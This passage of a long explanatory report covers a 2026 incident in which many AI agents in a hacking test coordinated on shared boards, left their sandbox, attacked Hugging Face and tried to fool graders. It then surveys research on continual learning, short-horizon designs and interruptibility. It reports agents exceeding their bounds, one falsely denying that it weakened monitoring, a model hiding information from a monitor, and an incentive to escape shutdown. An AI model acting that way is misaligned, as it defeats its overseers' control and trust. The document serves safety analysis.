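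The agents on the wiki were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that OpenAI and the researchers who found the messages agree on this. The wiki agents had timed tasks that involved finding information online, and they used the site to trade answers. NDTV adds that they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

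There is no evidence that either the wiki or the board in Artifactory led to the other. They more likely share an origin in training, because both began in May and OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least that month. Volunteers have since found more sites with similar messages, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

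OpenAI's silence about the wiki caused a separate argument. Seetharaman and Satter report that officials had known for weeks and said nothing while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that the wiki was unrelated and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. The agents involved were unrelated, but readers of the August reports would have wanted to know that similar agents had already written thousands of messages on a stranger's website. The visits on June 21 also raise the possibility that somebody at OpenAI knew much earlier, though an internet address doesn't show who was using it.

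### What the agents were trying to do

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on July 21, it said the models had been looking for solutions to the test. METR reached a different conclusion based on the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes as it reasons. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer, the software that would grade their work, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. About 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records.

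METR's reading is consistent with what the agents already knew. Many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and they knew how to produce the flag, so an answer key would have been of little use. They wanted to know what the second check they imagined would look for. The percentages are rough because METR had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the motives and did not have time to check the results carefully. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

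OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on persistence. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they went on. In October, ABC News reported two newer cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent intends no harm but goes too far in pursuing its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

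Persistence explains much of what happened in July. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other.

It does not explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Several tried experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to stop early after others urged it to, concluding "Sacrifice rational." It believed its own chances were already close to zero, but an agent that only wanted to finish its task would have had no reason to help the others. OpenAI therefore lists agents adopting other agents' goals as a separate cause. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute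 deadline.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Reuters and Axios both call the agents "rogue". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach objects that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

Much of OpenAI's account supports the sceptics. The company gave thousands of agents a shared service, set them tasks that nobody could complete, left its monitors off and kept testing after repeated warnings. These are ordinary failures of configuration and oversight. As in Emergence World, the setting also encouraged some of the conduct, because the agents were assigned to hack something. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, abstatisticalconsulting argues that the attack didn't require a sudden leap in ability, because models already known at the time were skilled enough.

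But poor configuration only explains how the agents were able to leave the sandbox. They had clear instructions about which flaw to use, and METR found that they often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, so the situation did not force the others to join. In all the transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried.

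The disagreement is partly about what "rogue" means. The word fits if it means knowingly going beyond one's instructions, but there is only weak evidence that the agents had a lasting aim opposed to the developer's. Their aims came from the test. They frequently tried to get past automatic checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. METR was not allowed to investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

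Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. These cases fit the sceptical view better than OpenAI's does, because the developer had opened the network by accident and given the models false information about it. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, since the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so the problem is not specific to one laboratory's set-up.

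### How much the length of the runs and the lack of review mattered

OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. This doesn't show that an agent becomes more dangerous as it runs, because even if the risk per hour stayed constant, an agent that works for three days would have more chances to come across a message board than one that works for an hour. Once the attack was under way, agents joined soon after discovering the board, so taking part did not require a long run.

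Long runs mattered more for how the agents organised themselves. On July 9, the agent that had started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran. Because the board preserved what each agent had learned, thousands of separate runs resembled one long run. A time limit on each agent would not have changed this unless OpenAI had also cleared the shared storage.

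The lack of review probably mattered more than the length of the runs. OpenAI had software that reads chains of thought and flags misconduct, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after using the incident to improve its monitoring methods. The events of June 27 also show that an alert is not enough if the person who receives it sees no reason to stop the run.

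Instructions and safeguards also made a large difference. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Capability was therefore necessary for the attack but did not make it inevitable. Still, that reduction is less reassuring with tens of thousands of agents. A hundredth of 700 is seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials and share them with the rest.

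OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents still found each other, which they could not have done without a service they all shared. In this case, isolating the agents from one another was as important as isolating them from the outside world.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the testing environment and tightened its sandboxes. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

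OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This would have been much faster than the response on July 19, but an hour is still a long time for such agents. That afternoon, the agents took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account within 49 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases automatically.

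OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Both changes address the causes of behaviour that monitoring can only detect, but OpenAI has not yet shown how well they work over long runs.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

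## Reinforcement learning designed to continue for an agent's whole life

OpenAI used long runs to test what its models could do, but some reinforcement learning researchers want to build agents that learn from everything they do for as long as they exist, with no separate training period and no planned end. Their experiments have been much more modest, mostly with simulated robots that run for a few million steps. Still, these experiments provide some of the best evidence of what happens when an agent learns for a long time without starting over.

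### Rewards in a task that never ends

A *continuing* task goes on indefinitely, unlike an episodic task such as a video game, which ends and starts again. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet traffic, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre.

In an episodic task, the agent can maximise its total reward per episode. In a continuing task the total may grow without limit, so it cannot be used to compare policies. The usual solution is to give later rewards less weight. The agent maximises the expected value of

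$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, this amounts to assuming that the interaction has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. It would then last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, a number called the effective horizon. For an investor who adjusts a portfolio daily, *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives an effective horizon of 100 trading days at $\gamma=0.99$.

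Naik and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose that either choice brings the agent back to the start after five steps. The larger reward is then worth $2\gamma^4$ at the moment of choice:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Value of 1 now | Value of 2 later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
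| 0.8 | 5 steps | 1 | 0.82 | 1 now |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 | 1.31 | 2 later |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 | 1.92 | 2 later |

An agent that runs forever can still be short-sighted. If it acts once a second with a discount factor of 0.99, its effective horizon is under two minutes.

The main alternative is to maximise the average reward per step,

$$\bar r(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\right],$$

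where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. In the example, the averages are 0.2 and 0.4, so the agent always waits for the larger reward. Naik and colleagues prefer this objective, partly because the right discount factor depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance. Discounting can also rank one policy above another in some situations and below it in others. An agent that cannot represent every possible policy then has no clear best choice.

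But temporary gains and losses don't affect the long-run average. *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an example in which every policy that eventually reaches the one rewarding position has the same average, however long it takes. An accident the agent can recover from doesn't change the average either, however large the loss. If an agent earns 1 per step but once loses a million in an accident, its average after $T$ steps is $1-10^6/T$, which approaches 1 as $T$ grows. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) proposes objectives for continual learning that take risk into account.

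Discounting can also lead an agent to accept later harm. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can take a reward of 10 immediately, or rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps. At a discount factor of 0.5, the second option is worth 12.5, so the agent chooses it and suffers the loss. At 0.9, it is worth only 4.5, so the agent takes the 10. Shortening an agent's horizon, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, can therefore make it disregard later damage.

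### What resets were hiding

Many real tasks cannot be restarted, but resets make learning much easier. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested four standard algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, for 3 million steps per run. On three of the tasks, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Results on these tasks generally improved a great deal when the team returned the robot to a starting position at random, even if only rarely.

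A humanoid robot that was supposed to stand up got stuck near the ground, and a reset would have given it another chance. In a swimming robot, one of the angles drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns. The robot's posture was the same after each turn, but its network had not received such a value before. When the team converted the angle to keep it within one turn, three of the four algorithms did much better. A developer who tested this robot only in short episodes would probably never have found the fault.

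All the algorithms also did badly with large discount factors, which makes it hard to train a far-sighted agent. Subtracting the estimated average reward from each reward reduced this problem but did not remove it.

### Agents that never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define the field's central problem as one in which "the best agents never stop learning". To make this precise, they choose a set of simpler agents, the *basis* $\Lambda_B$. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights could be one member. A learning rule moves the agent from member to member as it gains experience. An agent $\lambda$ has stopped learning if, after some possible history $h$, it behaves like a single member of the basis forever:

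$$\exists h\ \exists \lambda_B\in\Lambda_B\ \forall h':\quad \lambda(hh')=\lambda_B(hh'),$$

where $h'$ is any possible continuation of that history. If this never happens, the agent is a continual learner. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

In one example, an agent moves around a grid that switches at random between ten versions with different walls and rewards, on average once every 1,000 steps. An agent with a constant learning rate received more reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero.

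Whether an agent counts as continually learning depends on the basis. Take a controller that turns a heater on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. If the basis contains only "always on" and "always off", the controller counts as never ceasing to learn, because it keeps switching between them, but if the basis also contains "on when cold", it has nothing to learn. Sigaud and colleagues criticised this definition for counting endless switching as learning. Abel and colleagues reply that a sensible basis usually follows from practical limits, such as the size of a network.

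For language-model agents, there are at least two sensible choices of basis. An OpenClaw agent has stopped learning if the basis is the set of possible weight settings, but it may be a continual learner if the basis is the set of possible versions of its memory files. A developer's assurance that a deployed agent does not learn therefore means little unless the developer specifies what stays fixed.

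A continual learner also has no final version to test. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all its past experience is training and all its future experience is testing. They propose measuring its regret, which is how much more reward it could have expected if it had systematically changed its policy, starting from each situation it actually reached. This measure suits a world that nobody can reset, but it would be a poor measure of safety. If a robot breaks its only arm, no change of policy helps from then on, so its average regret falls towards zero.

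### The Alberta Plan and the "era of experience"

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a five-to-ten-year research programme. Its agents would learn and plan at every step, with no special training periods. The programme has twelve stages, which lead from simple prediction problems to complete agents. In the eleventh, an agent invents its own subtasks, learns skills for them, and replaces those that do not prove useful.

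Nearly everything in such an agent could change except its reward signal and basic algorithms. Sutton and colleagues give low priority to methods that rely on human assistance, because such methods do not scale with computing power. They do not say who would watch the agent or how anyone would stop it. That is understandable in a plan for basic research, but someone would need to answer these questions before deploying such an agent.

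Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply similar ideas to the agents they expect to follow language models. They argue that systems trained mainly on human data cannot go far beyond human knowledge, and that future agents should instead learn mostly from their own experience, in a continuous *stream* that lasts for months or years. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and exercise over many months. Its reward would depend on measurements such as resting heart rate rather than on an expert's opinion of its advice.

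One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by humans, generated 100 million more, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. But AlphaProof learned with a proof checker, an almost perfect test of success. Heart rate is a much weaker test, since an assistant could lower it by recommending medication the user does not need.

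### Would such agents be safer?

Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting for long periods would give people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also expect these agents to be harder to interpret if they stop reasoning in human ways. But they claim three safety benefits.

One argument for lifelong learning is that an agent can adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, and can notice when its behaviour upsets people. But such adaptation is not automatic. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With PPO, a widely used algorithm, the robot did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, and after 20 million the robot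 was failing in every episode. Modified versions of PPO did much better.

An agent that can learn to work around a broken sensor might also learn to work around a monitor or an off switch, since these can reduce its reward too. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

Silver and Sutton also expect people to correct a faulty reward function over time. A neural network would combine measurements into a reward, and users' feedback would adjust that network. If an agent that makes paperclips began to consume the world's resources, signs of human concern would change its reward before it finished. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee perfect alignment.

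Being able to correct a reward is an advantage over having one fixed forever, but people have to notice the problem in time. An agent that acts once a minute takes 10,080 actions between weekly reviews. It might also learn to influence the feedback, as the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation did when it granted refunds to get high ratings. Silver and Sutton concede that people would also have fewer chances to act on what they see.

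Their last argument is that real-world experiments take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. This is true of drug trials, but much less so of software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, went through 80 rounds of self-modification in two weeks.

### Robots that learn to undo their actions

Robotics researchers have measured how far they can reduce human intervention. A robot arm that pushes a block off a table cannot practise again until someone puts the block back. This state is *irreversible* for the robot because none of its own actions can undo it. This hardly matters in an episodic simulation, which resets after each episode, but a robot left alone may stay stuck for the rest of its run.

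In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the robot to its starting state. Before the forward policy takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the system estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, this value is the estimated probability that the robot can get back. When the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the system blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

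On a simulated puck-pushing task, this method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and earned more reward. In a simple grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent down.

The system cannot recognise a danger until the robot has experienced it or something similar, so some failures are unavoidable. It also treats all failures as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it only in simulation, where software could check exactly whether the robot was back at the start. Returning to the start is not enough for agents that deal with people, because people can remember a post after the agent has deleted it.

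### Robots that ask for help

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise when they were stuck. Their system, PAINT, estimates the probability that the robot can still recover and calls a person if it falls below 50%. The person resets the robot and labels some of its recent states as reversible or irreversible. PAINT also gives irreversible states a lower reward than all others, so the robot learns to avoid them.

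The person does not have to label every state. A robot that gets stuck stays stuck, so all the reversible states in a record come before all the irreversible ones. The person can find where the robot got stuck by labeling the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Each label halves the stretch left to check, so a record of 100,000 steps needs only about 17 labels.

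The robots asked for help 80 times when moving a mug and 124 times when inserting a peg, or roughly once every 25,000 steps, and they asked less often as training continued. In a maze, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels, while earlier methods needed 200,000. It erred on the side of caution, classifying everything except the path to the goal as irreversible.

But if a new kind of trap appears late in training, PAINT may not detect it and may request help too late. In some experiments, the robot acted at random for a while after classifying itself as stuck, to learn more about irreversible states. This made learning more efficient in simulation but could be dangerous if a robot did it near people.

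With PAINT, a robot calls for help when it can no longer do its task, not when it might hurt someone. An agent that can still make progress by breaking a rule would not call. This kind of alarm would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which kept finding new things to try.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network that keeps learning can become worse at old tasks as it trains on new ones (*catastrophic forgetting*). It can also become worse at learning anything new (*loss of plasticity*), as the ant-like robot did.

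The key experiment on plasticity used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Dohare and colleagues trained one network on thousands of pairs of categories, such as cats and houses, teaching it to distinguish one pair at a time. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an early version of the work, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear network. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because each test covered only the pair the network had just learned.

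In these networks, many units became inactive or too similar to each other. The team's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, occasionally gives some of the least-used units new random weights. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation kept the network able to learn, as did a simpler method that keeps all the weights small. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity lasted "apparently indefinitely", but this is an extrapolation, since the ImageNet comparison covered 5,000 tasks.

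Continual backpropagation might also create a safety problem. It measures a unit's usefulness with a running average in which any observation loses half its weight after about 69 updates. A unit that matters only in rare emergencies could therefore seem useless, and the algorithm might replace it. The agent could then lose a safety response while still learning everything else very well. The experiments did not test this, because they focused on learning new tasks, not remembering rare ones.

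### Long-running agents in 2025 and 2026

The long-running agents of 2025 and 2026 have mostly avoided these problems by running with fixed weights, as the agents in Emergence World, Vending-Bench, OpenClaw and OpenAI's hacking test all did. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues against training an agent and then fixing its policy, which is still the usual practice.

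OpenClaw agents nevertheless have some of the features Silver and Sutton described. They act in the real world, run continuously, and carry information from one day to the next in notes and skills. Silver and Sutton count adaptation through an agent's context as learning, so they do not require the weights to change. The agents lack continual training on a reward based on real-world measurements.

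Systems that train their own weights have run for much less time. Shao and colleagues' self-training runs, for example, lasted 200 steps. But a model whose weights are fixed during a run can still learn between runs, as OpenAI's main research model may have done from the first message board.

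## Designs in which an agent's run ends

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn for months or years without a break. Other researchers have designed agents that stop working at a set point, or that consider only the near future when making choices. They mainly want to remove the incentive to gather resources and avoid shutdown. An agent that plans far ahead can have this incentive whatever its task, because both improve its chances of success later.

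### What a long horizon makes worthwhile

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that long-term planning agents in general, not just reinforcement learning agents, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

A small calculation shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per day, and there is a 1% chance each day that somebody shuts it down for good. If it simply works, its expected reward over $N$ days is

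$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} 0.99^t = \frac{1-0.99^N}{0.01}.$$

Alternatively, it can spend three days earning no reward while it copies itself to a computer that nobody else controls. If we assume for simplicity that nobody shuts it down during those three days or can do so afterwards, its reward is $N-3$.

| Days the agent plans ahead | Expected reward if it just works | Reward if it escapes first |
|---|---|---|
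| 10 | 9.6 | 7 |
| 30 | 26.0 | 27 |
| 365 | 97.4 | 362 |

Escape becomes worthwhile for the agent when the horizon reaches 26 days. Only the horizon differs between rows, while the task and the agent's abilities stay the same. The calculation shows an incentive to escape but doesn't predict that an agent will, since it may not be able to or may have learned to care about other things.

A narrow task does not by itself remove an agent's incentive to acquire resources. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) includes an example from Marvin Minsky in which a program that aims only to play the best possible game of chess could still benefit from converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. To remove the incentive, the task also needs limits on time and resources.

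Cohen, Kolt and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, refers to "AI systems that cannot be safely tested". A test that gives the agent no real chance to escape shows little about what the agent would do with one, while a test that does give it a real chance is dangerous, as OpenAI's hacking test turned out to be.

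They would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. To apply such a ban, a regulator would have to determine how far ahead an agent plans, which is different from how long it runs. An agent that runs forever may plan only minutes ahead if its discount factor is small, while an agent that runs for an hour could make plans for next year.

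### BoMAI: an agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit both the run and the horizon. Their design is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, where "myopic" means short-sighted. It works as follows:

1. An operator enters a room containing the computer and starts an episode. The only door locks.
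2. At each step the agent displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the operator presses the button that opens the door. In that case the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens.
4. The operator leaves, perhaps with a useful answer. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it.

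At step $j$ of episode $i$, the agent chooses its actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right],$$

where $m$ is the number of steps in an episode. The sum contains no reward from any later episode.

The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to leave the room first. By then all the rewards for that episode are final. Even if the agent could persuade the operator to seize a power station, this would not increase its total reward for the episode. The argument holds even if the agent knows about the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, notes that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without observing it.

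BoMAI learns across episodes by keeping a record of everything that has happened and updating its beliefs about the world. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, which is more likely when the agent expects to learn a lot from the mentor. The mentor's help becomes rarer over time, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The episodes can therefore continue indefinitely while the agent's objective in each one covers only that episode.

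The safety result rests on several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The agent's initial hypotheses include the true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. To guarantee this, the agent has to consider so many hypotheses that nobody could run the algorithm in practice.
- Any accurate hypothesis in which the agent's influence on the outside world affects its current reward needs more memory than the true one.

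The last assumption is needed because the agent must also *believe* that its rewards are final. It might suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer stores, which an accomplice could change after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever changed that number, this hypothesis fits the past as well as the true one. The designers therefore give each hypothesis an initial probability proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory it uses to compute what happens during an episode and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$, ten extra memory cells make a hypothesis 1,024 times less likely at the start. A hypothesis that must track the outside world during an episode should need extra cells. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless hypotheses approaches 1.

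The evidence for this assumption is thin. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter found that successful programs on a reinforcement learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This finding supports only the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model.

The guarantee also applies only eventually. The informal argument for the early episodes is that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge. An agent based on a language model would have detailed knowledge of the outside world before it learned what an open door means.

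Even if the design works as intended, the agent earns its reward for a convincing answer, which may not be correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider this manageable, since a team of operators could ask in the next episode for the best argument against the previous proposal. That seems right for a mathematical proof, but a persuasive, faulty design for a medicine could hurt people before the next episode, and the agent would have no reason to prevent that harm.

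### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

BoMAI has not been built. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tested a related idea at Google DeepMind, partly on language models. The method limits how far ahead the training algorithm optimizes, not how long the agent runs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

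$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

so an action can earn credit for anything that follows from it. MONA replaces this with

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge without seeing the result. An agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to help.

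The purpose is to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model processed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A separate monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team designed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time.

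With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. For two applications that were identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about the English applicant's. When the team changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards achieved about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made little difference. Unlike MONA, ordinary training also rewarded the model for whatever hint it had left in the first step when its decision in the second step was correct.

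Obeying the rule limited how accurate decisions could be in this experiment. A decision based on cash flow alone is right 70% of the time, while one based on nationality could always be right. But a lower measured score does not always mean worse work. In another experiment, models wrote their own tests for a program and then wrote the program. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

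The drawback is more serious when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. That judgement seems less sound after the break-ins of 2026, although nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented them.

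A third experiment varied the agent's horizon. In a grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected the box in the hole. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and collect the reward twice. With a horizon of one step, the agent did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the overseer's judgement was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but the team could still find one too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. Finding such a horizon would be much harder outside a grid world.

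MONA also depends on the overseer's independence. When the team based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden use of nationality returned, because approval now depended on outcomes. MONA also cannot prevent reward hacking within a single step, so developers have to keep the steps small enough for an overseer to judge. It removes only the incentive that this training would have created, and a model may have acquired other aims earlier. The method cannot stop a model once it is running.

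### Bounded services

In a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler questions whether people need agents with open-ended goals. Drexler describes AI systems in the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) as doing roughly what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The online reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts AI services of this kind with agents that pursue open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

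Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translation system might benefit from knowing a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, but its task ends when the text is translated. Acquiring more computers for next year or preventing its own replacement would not help with that task. A system can therefore be highly intelligent without having a long horizon.

In this model, developers train a service for a specific task and subtract points for computing costs and unwanted side effects. Drexler expects strong optimisation of this kind to remove abilities that the task does not need. The finished service does not change itself while it works. Developers collect experience from many copies, use it to build the next version, and can test that version before release. A fleet of self-driving cars can learn this way from millions of miles a day without any car rewriting its own software.

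Development as a whole could then be open-ended even though every service has a fixed task, since each new version might be both surprising and understandable in retrospect. The Darwin Gödel Machine had part of this structure, because it ran for a fixed number of rounds and used outside tests.

Drexler also argues that self-modifying general agents would add little of value to such services. The popularity of OpenClaw is some evidence against this, because many of its users want an assistant that stays on and remembers them. But a programming agent that fixes one bug and stops fits Drexler's description well, as does much other commercial AI.

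Services can also combine into a less bounded system. Drexler warns that connected services might behave like a single risky agent, and lists conditions that make collusion easier, including similar systems with a shared history, repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and a goal that some of them can reach without the rest. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 met all of these conditions. Each had a limited task, but nearly all of those in the attack used the same model and could read each other's messages. Drexler expects large numbers to make collusion harder, but the number of agents gave little protection here because the attack did not need all of them to take part.

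### Safe interruptibility: a long run with a working stop button

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) accept that an agent may run and learn indefinitely, but want to ensure that it does not learn to avoid being stopped.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring the time the robot needs to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important. A robot might learn to disable its off switch by the same process.

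Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, not as an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a separate set of instructions, such as "stop moving". Otherwise it should learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term value of each action in each situation. After an action earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, they move this estimate towards a target:

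$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{actual}}).$$

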